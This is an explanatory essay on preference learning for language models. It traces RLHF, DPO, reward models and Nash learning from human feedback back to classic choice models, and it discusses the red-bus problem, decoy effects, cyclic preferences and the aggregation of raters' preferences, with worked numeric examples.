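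In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to bring raters' judgements closer to their own by writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Before seeing the Reddit post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which of two summaries was better and how confident they were. They judged summaries mainly by how well they would convey the post to someone who couldn't read it.

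The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

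Stiennon and colleagues also write that their approach to reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", a link missing from the 2017 paper, and they cite Joachims's 2002 paper on search clicks. This acknowledges a shared origin but is weak evidence of direct borrowing, because Christiano, a co-author, had already used the same loss for clips. The paper cites no conjoint studies.

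### From summaries to assistants

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to almost any written request. Their model, InstructGPT, learned mainly from requests typed by OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors worked out what each customer probably wanted and ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. The researchers asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the customer when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

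A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. With 33,000 prompts, the contractors' rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

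Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. Raters asked the model for help with tasks of their choice and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

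Reward models trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often both the least harmful and the least helpful reply. Training on both sets produced an assistant that was helpful with most requests and refused many harmful ones. Raters preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks.

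The researchers also translated reward scores into Elo ratings. A 1-point difference in score equals about 174 Elo points and means that the higher-scoring reply should win 73% of the time. For helpfulness, these predictions closely matched how often raters chose each reply. But the data left out every comparison in which a rater reported only the weakest preference, and the researchers ignored how strong the remaining preferences were. The scores may therefore overstate how often people would agree when two replies are close in quality.

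### Online votes as training data

People had already voted on millions of answers and comments online. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes using these votes to train reward models, which it calls preference models. This training was an added stage between ordinary language training and training on raters' comparisons.

| Source | Which text counts as better | Training pairs |
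|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | The answer with the higher score | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The version without suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

For Stack Exchange, the score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Without that extra point, an answer with 3 upvotes scores 2, while answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they are not paired for comparison. Small differences in upvotes between popular answers therefore often have no effect.

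This extra stage helped large models most when they later had only a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons to learn from. It helped even when the later task had little to do with the websites. Askell and colleagues got better results by teaching the model to label each text as good or bad than by teaching it the ranking. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with 500 later comparisons and 2 points higher with 5,000. They suspect that a model has to unlearn parts of a website's ranking before it can learn a different one. Bai and colleagues then used the same extra stage for their assistant's reward models.

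Upvotes also depend on how long people have been able to see a comment. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to correct for this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which they released in 2022 with 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment counts as better only if it received more votes without having been visible for longer.

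If a comment posted at 9 a.m. has 50 votes and one posted at noon has 30, the dataset records no preference between them, because the first comment had been up longer. If the noon comment has 60 votes, the dataset records it as better. Joachims had applied similar reasoning to clicks on search results.

The rule doesn't remove every distortion. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that some of the information in these preferences lies only in the relative length of the two comments, so a reward model can partly predict votes from length. Researchers still use the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) draws on four of the forums, which cover academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

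### Direct Preference Optimization

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Their derivation starts from the standard objective, the average score minus τ times the distance from the starting model. For a given prompt, let p₀(A) be the probability that the starting model writes answer A, p(A) the probability after training, and s(A) the answer's score.

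1. Find the policy that maximises the objective:

   p(A) = p₀(A) × exp(s(A)/τ) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀ × exp(s/τ) over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy follows McFadden's logit formula with k = 1/τ, except that it also weights each answer by its starting probability. No policy can do better, because the objective for any policy equals τ log Z minus τ times its distance from this one, and a distance is never negative.

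2. Rearrange the formula to give the score:

   s(A) = τ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) + τ log Z

3. Put the scores of A and B into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so τ log Z is the same for both and cancels:

   P(A over B) = logistic(τ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − τ log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

The loss is the one that trains a reward model, but here it adjusts the language model itself.

The cancellation matters because nobody can calculate Z. GPT-2 builds text from a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-fragment answers. Ziegler and colleagues had published the formula in step 1 four years earlier, but they used it only to estimate how close their training came to the best possible result.

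A prompt with only three possible answers shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and τ is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | New probability | log(new/starting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The last column gives the original scores minus log Z, which is 1.03 here. The differences between the scores are still exactly 1, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only those differences.

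Direct Preference Optimization therefore takes advantage of an old limitation, which is that comparisons do not determine the zero point of each prompt's scores. Rafailov and colleagues call this a "well-known under-specification issue" and prove that it affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The derivation depends on the choice model, however, because Z might not cancel if raters' choices depended on more than the difference between two scores.

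If training halves the probabilities of both answers, the loss stays the same. A model can therefore become less likely to write the preferred answer, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers that the rater never saw.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering in conversations. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used methods of its kind. Developers often apply it to a fixed set of existing comparisons, so they skip the 2017 system's loop of training the agent and asking new questions about its behaviour.

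### Judgements without raters

The same losses work if a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness. People write a set of principles, called a constitution, and the model applies them when it compares two answers. Developers also use more specific rubrics that list what a good answer should contain. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring raters, and the written principles or rubrics make the standard explicit. But if one model makes all the judgements, its consistent biases will affect the whole dataset, whereas the biases of different raters may partly cancel out.

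For some tasks, a program can check the answer. In an early version of this approach in 2021, Askell and colleagues had models write Python functions, ran tests on them, and paired code that passed with code that failed. A preference model trained on these pairs was hardly better at picking out working code than a model trained to imitate correct functions. Developers now often use the test result itself as the reward when they train models for mathematics and programming. Unlike comparisons, test results provide a reward with a fixed zero and unit, but they reward only what the tests cover.

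Researchers still collect human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, is an open dataset of human judgements that covers a range of tasks and languages. Companies can also collect feedback from people who use their chatbots. But this dataset and a training recipe from 2022 are not enough to establish what share of a commercial chatbot's training in 2026 depends on human comparisons.

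### Language models as respondents

Researchers have also used the method to measure what language models themselves prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the models would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B".

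The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers into a probability for each pair. They then fitted Thurstone's model, assuming that fluctuations in utility were independent but letting their size differ between outcomes, which is less restrictive than Case V. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used active query selection to pick the most informative pairs, as conjoint researchers do.

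Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

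The most striking results were exchange rates between human lives. A conjoint analyst can use part-worths to calculate how many dollars a better zoom is worth. Mazeika and colleagues similarly calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. For N lives in a given country, they fitted

U(N) = a × log(N) + b

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first country has the same utility as ten in the second, because log(10) is 2.3. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers found that about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life.

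These ratios are very sensitive to the fitted curve. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would mean one life was worth a hundred. A modest bias in the answers can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate.

A model's answers may depend on the order and wording of the options, and averaging over both orders removes only part of the problem. Suppose a model's scores favour X over Y by 1 point, but it adds 3 points to whichever option comes first. Under the logistic formula, it chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when X comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a difference of only 0.2 points. Averaging preserves the direction of the preference but makes it look much weaker, and a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent between all options.

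Position bias alone can't explain the main result, because it would not produce a consistent ranking after averaging. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models answered more consistently when the same comparison appeared in different forms. Wording is harder to rule out, because if a phrase in one description makes a model more likely to choose that outcome, the outcome will win more often against every other one, and the ranking can still be consistent. A convincing test would describe the same outcomes in several ways and check whether the exchange rates stayed the same.

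The models also had no option to rate two groups of lives as equally valuable. Bigman and Gray had criticized the Moral Machine for the same limitation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a similar forced choice and counts an answer that is neither "A" nor "B" as half a vote for each, so a refusal to rank lives affects the data in the same way as indifference between them.

That study used between 136 and 168 outcomes in each domain and presented every sampled pair in both orders. The fitted utilities almost always rose with the number of lives saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). This is good evidence that the method detects simple preferences within a group, such as saving more people from the same country, but it doesn't test the comparisons between countries that the exchange rates depend on. The study also reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their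 behaviour, so consistent answers may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

Language models don't get tired, which removes one difficulty that shaped conjoint analysis. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), researchers asked a model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. Each person in Toubia and colleagues' business school survey answered only 12 questions. With 102,960 answers from a single respondent, random error is small, but repeating a question cannot correct bias in its wording.

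## What happens when choices do not fit a single consistent scale?

The choice models described so far give each option a score and predict choices from the scores alone. People do not always choose that way, and economists and psychologists knew of three exceptions long before anyone trained a chatbot. A near-copy of one option can take customers only from that option. An option that hardly anybody wants can make another one more popular. People can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

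### The red bus and the blue bus

Gerard Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's choice axiom is best known from McFadden's version, which uses buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the new bus should halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's share unchanged, as Blavatskyy (2023) summarises the argument.

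| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Logit prediction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sensible prediction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The logit model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a red bus doesn't change the odds of a commuter choosing the car over the blue bus. If half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, those odds are 1 to 1. When the company paints some of its buses red and the two colours are equally popular, the model predicts that the share of commuters who drive will fall from a half to a third. With ten equally popular colours of bus, it predicts that only one commuter in eleven will drive.

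The error comes from treating the noise as independent across options, which Luce's formula requires when it is derived from Gumbel noise. But if the noise stands for whatever the analyst doesn't know about a commuter, as McFadden thought, the two buses should share it, because someone who hates waiting at bus stops will hate it whatever the colour of the bus.

The same thing can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose half of all raters prefer a short answer to some question and half prefer a detailed one. Then a third answer is added, which is the detailed one with a few words changed. Luce's formula predicts that each answer will get a third of the choices, but the short one should keep its half. Near-copies are rare among ways of getting to work but common in text, because a language model asked the same question several times often gives much the same answer in different words.

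### Older remedies

Economists developed several models that let similar options share their noise. Nested logit puts similar options into a group. With v for an option's score, the group's score is

λ × log(sum of exp(v/λ) over the group)

People choose between groups by the logit formula, then choose within the group by the same formula, with each score v divided by λ. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how distinct the group's members are. If every score is 0, the two buses have a combined worth of 2^λ. When λ = 1 this is 2, as in the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0 it falls toward 1, which is also the car's worth, so the car's share of commuters approaches half. The analyst has to choose the groups in advance, which is easy for transport but hard for text.

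Probit with correlated noise goes back to Thurstone's full law, which included a correlation r for every pair that Case V later dropped. If the noise is normal and the two buses' noise has a correlation of 1, the car's share again stays at one half.

Mixed logit lets the scores vary from person to person, applies the logit formula to each person and averages the resulting choice probabilities. Suppose half the commuters score the car 3 points above either bus, and the other half score either bus 3 points above the car. Each commuter's choices obey Luce's axiom, but the averaged probabilities don't, because the new bus takes most of its passengers from the old one.

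| Model | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 33% | 33% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Probit, correlation of 0.9 between buses | 45% | 28% |
| Mixed logit, as above | 47% | 27% |

Conjoint researchers who adopted hierarchical Bayes to get part-worths for individuals also got a partial remedy for the bus problem, because the method lets scores vary from person to person. The remedy is also known in AI research, since Sang Truong's lecture slides for a Stanford course list a 2000 paper on mixed logit by McFadden and Kenneth Train.

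### How a menu can reward the wrong answer

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how near-identical answers affect a reward model. In its simplest example, 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and no rater cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. Raters choose from three answers, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes evenly between its two answers, so the three answers receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the votes. Luce's formula then gives the less popular kind a score that is log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher. If raters chose between one answer of each kind, the popular kind would score log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher.

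Training magnifies the mistake. Xu and colleagues prove that as the data grow and the penalty for leaving the starting model becomes relatively small, the language model ends up writing only the less popular kind of answer. Direct Preference Optimization fails in the same way. The failure occurs when the popular kind's support among raters is lower than its average share of the answers on menus that contain both kinds. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that share is 66% on menus of four, so 60% support is not enough to prevent the failure. The failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already writes mostly popular answers. On menus of two, the share is always half, so support from any majority of raters is enough.

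Another test used real text answering the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to want an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When the training menus had one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The simulated raters chose an informative answer equally often in both conditions, so only the menu had changed. The test demonstrates the mechanism on one question with simulated raters, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

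The format of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments was vulnerable to this error, since raters chose one of four texts and the reward model used Luce's formula. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs may help, but whether it does depends on the conversion. In the example with three answers, suppose the data record only that the chosen answer beat the other two. For every 100 menus, the less popular kind wins 80 comparisons against the popular kind and loses 60, so its fitted score is still 0.29 higher. If raters rank all three answers, it wins 80 and loses 120, which puts the two kinds in the correct order. Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings for InstructGPT and split them into pairs, so their data were not vulnerable to this particular error.

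Some methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it scores each exact wording by its log-probability. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and that each idea can be worded in 10 ways. The method then produces the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second idea has 100 wordings instead, the first idea's share falls to 13%. Longer answers can usually be worded in more ways, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour them.

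Xu and colleagues illustrate the bus problem with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. They cite Luce as well as McFadden's 1974 paper, but not Debreu's objection or the remedies economists developed in response, and they leave designing a better method to future work. In that sense, alignment researchers had rediscovered the problem. One of their models even has the form of a mixed logit, though they call it a "soft choice model".

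### What pairs cannot reveal

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) cite Debreu, McFadden and Train and take up the probit remedy. They ask what data could show which options have correlated noise.

With three or more options, no number of pairwise choices can determine both the average utilities and their correlations, because infinitely many combinations of the two give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair. If the car and the two buses are equally popular on average, people split evenly between the options in every pair, whether the buses are nearly identical or have nothing in common.

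A choice from all three options does reveal how similar the buses are, because the car wins a third of the time if they are unrelated and nearly half the time if they are almost the same. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, up to the choice of zero and unit. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and no method can do much better. Fitting a model that allows for similarity requires menus of three, even though they can mislead a standard reward model.

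In their tests, each model saw how a person ranked four options and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. On artificial data in which every option was equally popular and only the correlations mattered, the logit and the probit trained on pairs both scored 50%, the same as guessing. The probit trained on best-of-three choices scored 79%. The differences were much smaller on real data, where some options were more popular than others, a pattern the logit can capture. On one set of sushi rankings, the probit trained on best-of-three choices scored 68% and the logit 66%. On jokes and most of the film datasets, these two models tied.

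Correlations matter more when a system offers several options at once. Under the logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. Under the better probit, it was sea urchin and tuna, because people who dislike one often like the other. Viappiani and Boutilier's recommendation sets covered different tastes for the same reason. Correlations help less when a chatbot writes a single answer for an unknown user, although they would help it use a particular user's earlier choices to predict what they want.

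The bus problem therefore has a solution in theory, one that its inventors would recognise. But the real tests used food, jokes and films, so it is still unclear how much the solution would improve a chatbot.

### Decoys and compromises

A near-copy of an option takes choices away from it, but a decoy, which is similar but clearly worse, draws choices to it. Suppose customers are evenly divided between a $200 camera with a 3× zoom and a $400 camera with a 5× zoom. The shop adds a $450 camera that also has a 5× zoom and is no better in any other way. Hardly anyone buys it, but it makes the $400 camera look like a better deal, and that camera's share rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the effect in 1982. In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the related compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the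 middle of the range. Researchers have since disputed how robust such effects are outside experiments that describe each product with a few numbers.

No random utility model can produce the decoy effect, no matter how its noise is correlated. In these models, a person buys the $400 camera if its noisy utility is the highest on the menu. Adding a new camera can take buyers from the $400 camera but can't raise its utility above that of the $200 camera, so the $400 camera's share can't rise. Nested logit, probit and mixed logit all have this limit, so none of the remedies for the bus problem works here.

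Raters may encounter decoys whenever they see several answers together. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and one might have been a slightly worse version of another, which could have raised the better version's rank. A reward model that scores each answer separately would learn this as if the answer itself were better. Truong's slides list context-dependent choice as a criticism of choice models, with the partial rebuttal that researchers can always add more context to the model. Here, that would mean recording which other answers the rater saw.

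Xu et al. and Cherapanamjeri et al. test only for similarity effects. Decoy and compromise effects among raters seem neglected, and the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show one group of raters two answers and another group the same two plus a decoy, then compare how often each group chose the answer the decoy was meant to favor.

### Preferences that run in a circle

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Cycles can arise even when people follow a sensible rule. Suppose a rater compares answers of 100, 150 and 200 words, each slightly more accurate than the one before. If two answers differ by 75 words or less, the rater picks the more accurate one. If they differ by more, the rater picks the shorter one. The rater then prefers the 150-word answer to the 100-word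 one and the 200-word answer to the 150-word one, but the 100-word answer to the 200-word one.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. All three answers then have the same number of wins, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, although raters were nearly unanimous on each one.

Amos Tversky's 1969 work is the usual reference for cycles in one person's choices. Munos, Valko and colleagues cite it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but say that researchers have long studied whether people really have such preferences. They add that a group's pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Some evidence suggests that cycles are not a large problem. Bradley found no sign of misfit in his taste test, and Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles in the answers of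 large language models, though neither result covers human judgements of chatbot answers.

Researchers in this area are aware of the older work on cyclic preferences. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for example, cites Kenneth May's 1954 paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most theoretical studies use models that rule cycles out. It says that this assumption often simplifies the derivations, but calls it a decisive disadvantage. The field has therefore knowingly kept the assumption, while some researchers try to do without it.

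### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts how often people would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it never has to give an answer a score of its own. But without scores there is nothing to maximise, so they need a different goal for training. They look for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

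choose π to maximise the minimum, over every rival policy π′, of P(π beats π′)

This is a game between two policies, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to give that answer every time. If the answers beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to choose among them at random, with a set probability for each.

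Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A reward model would rank A first because it has the most wins, but a policy that always wrote A would lose 60% of its contests against one that always wrote C. The equilibrium policy writes A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. It wins half its contests against any of the three responses, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

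The full method subtracts a penalty, τ times the distance from the starting model, from each side's result. Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium, and that their algorithm approaches it by repeating three steps:

1. Form an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting model.
2. Work out how often each possible answer would beat the opponent's answers.
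3. Start from the opponent's probabilities and raise those of the answers that win more often.

After T rounds, the distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, but a language model has far too many possible answers to store this way. In a summarization test judged by a large language model, the best version beat an ordinary RLHF model 60% of the time, while several other versions lost to the RLHF model or roughly tied with it. Munos and colleagues say the test was meant to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior.

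High scores and frequent wins are different goals even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy writes an answer worth 30 points one time in five and an answer worth 0 otherwise, while another always writes answers worth 2. The first averages 6 points but loses about 70% of comparisons with the second. Whether it is the better policy depends on whether a 30-point answer is really that much better, and choices are a poor guide to such large gaps. Nash learning doesn't rely on the size of these gaps, but it also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. When preferences form a cycle, it chooses among the answers at random, which seems reasonable for poems but less so for medical advice, where a cycle may only mean that raters were careless.

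Later work has focused on the algorithms. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the reward model and add a second part for cycles. For answers A and B, the model predicts

P(A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B))

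where r is an ordinary score and c can go round in a circle. In the simplest version, each answer also has a vector of length 1 in a plane, and

c(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If three answers have equal scores and vectors 120 degrees apart, c is 0.87 between each answer and the next around the circle, so each beats the next about 70% of the time. A fourth answer with a score 3 points higher beats each of them at least 88% of the time, because c can never be lower than −1.

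Huang and colleagues use an earlier theorem that any preference function of this kind splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. They also prove that for any fixed number of vector dimensions, there is some cycle that a rival model with only the cyclic part cannot represent together with an answer that beats every member of the cycle.

The evidence that this helps in practice is weaker. On cycles that Huang and colleagues constructed from an existing dataset, their model learned faster and more accurately than the rival. On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, its average accuracy was 57.6% with a small language model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry, and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 70.1%. With the larger model, however, it was less accurate than Bradley-Terry on mathematics, at 60.1% compared with 64.5%. Huang and colleagues also found that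 the vectors did not average to zero, although the theory requires them to, and suggest that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. The gains might therefore come from the model's greater flexibility and not from cycles in people's preferences. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same raters to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C several times, and check whether there are more cycles than chance can explain.

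### Why a wrong model can still work

RLHF has produced useful assistants despite these problems. In its defence, Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, even if it doesn't predict choice probabilities correctly. They show that the Bradley-Terry model has this property and that ordinary classifiers can be trained to have it too.

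This is a good defence if developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, because any scores that rank the answers the same way lead to the same pick. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores matter. In the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores of 0, 1 and 2 made the trained model write the best answer 53% of the time. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 would give the same ranking but raise that figure to more than 99.9%.

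The fitted order can also be wrong. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so social choice theorists call it the Condorcet winner. But B always beats C, so if each pair is compared 100 times, B wins 140 comparisons and A wins only 120. The Bradley-Terry fit follows total wins and ranks B first. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. This violation of independence differs from the one in the bus problem because no rater ever sees more than two answers at once.

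A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced such a reversal. With two options, the policy trained by RLHF almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when the data included a third option, it almost always chose the other of the original two. A maximal lottery, the equilibrium of Nash learning without the penalty, still chose the majority's favourite.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF performs well if it can fail like this. They argue that developers usually pay only one rater to judge each pair, so every comparison in the data has a result of 100% or 0%. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins possible, so the reward model must rank it first. They call this consistency "largely incidental" because it results from saving money.

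The theorem holds for the recorded judgements, but it doesn't cover the population of raters behind them. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. A reward model that fits these judgements will therefore rank B, the wrong answer, first slightly more often than A, the right one. A network that learns from many similar prompts will also tend to average their results, which brings back the percentages that the theorem excludes.

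When several raters compare each pair of answers, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which puts answer A first. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% majority.

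## What is lost when many people's preferences are fitted by one model?

A majority vote picks a winner from each pair of answers and discards the preferences of those who disagreed. An ordinary reward model retains the percentage of raters who preferred each answer, but it still gives each answer only one score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this assumes combining raters' judgements recovers the true signal when they disagree. That is reasonable if some raters misread the answers, but not if they want different things. Marketing researchers could not ignore differences in what people want, because customers who want something else buy it from a competitor.

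### The average customer

*Representing Heterogeneity in Consumer Response Models* (DeSarbo, Ansari and colleagues, 1997) describes a market with two equally sized groups of customers. One group treats a high price as a sign of quality and buys more as the price rises, while the other wants the cheapest brand. A single line fitted to all the customers is flat, which suggests that price has no effect even though it matters to every one of them.

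Averages can mislead even when researchers know each person's part-worths. Sawtooth Software's *Why Conduct Market Simulations?* gives an example with three people and three colours.

| | Blue | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Person B | 0 | 65 | 75 |
| Person C | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 35 |

Red has the highest average, but nobody would choose it if all three colours were on sale. It might still suit a company that can make only one colour and has no competitors, because everyone likes it fairly well.

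Marketing researchers moved from one set of part-worths for the whole market to one for each segment, and then to one for each person. Hierarchical Bayes made individual estimates practical, and these tended to predict choices better.

Standard reward models returned to fitting an average person, as earlier models had fitted an average customer. Liu and colleagues point out that these reward models assume all raters judge in the same way. *PEBS* (2026) addresses one resulting problem in data where raters score answers from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole scale and others only part of it, so a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no real one. The paper's method estimates how each rater uses the scale and pulls the estimates towards the average, as hierarchical Bayes does. *PEBS* calls this partial pooling "the classical fix", but it is not part of standard RLHF.

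### A compromise that neither group wants

Suppose 55 accountants and 45 beginners judge four answers to a question about mortgages. One answer is technical, one is simple, one mixes the two styles, and the last is a wordier version of the mixed answer. Everyone compares every pair and always picks the one they prefer. The utilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Utility for accountants | Utility for beginners | Average utility | Wins out of 300 | Fitted score |
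|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 165 | 0.16 |
| Simple | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 135 | −0.16 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 0.53 |
| Wordy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | −0.53 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives the mixed answer the highest score, although neither group ranks it first and each would get five times as much value from its favourite. The model also predicts that 59% of people prefer the mixed answer to the technical one, but 55% actually prefer the technical one. The mixed answer leads because it beats the wordy one every time. Without the wordy answer, the technical answer would come first with 110 wins out of 200 comparisons, ahead of the mixed answer with 100 and the simple one with 90.

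In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that is roughly how often an option beats a randomly drawn rival. In this example, the Borda count is 67% for the mixed answer, 55% for the technical one, 45% for the simple one and 33% for the wordy one, the same order as the fitted scores. The result applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is the rater's profession, but it could also be the instructions the rater received or the day of the week.

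The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any option any score. It holds because the fitted model reproduces each option's total wins, as in Bradley's taste test, and when all pairs are equally common, an option with a higher score always has more expected wins.

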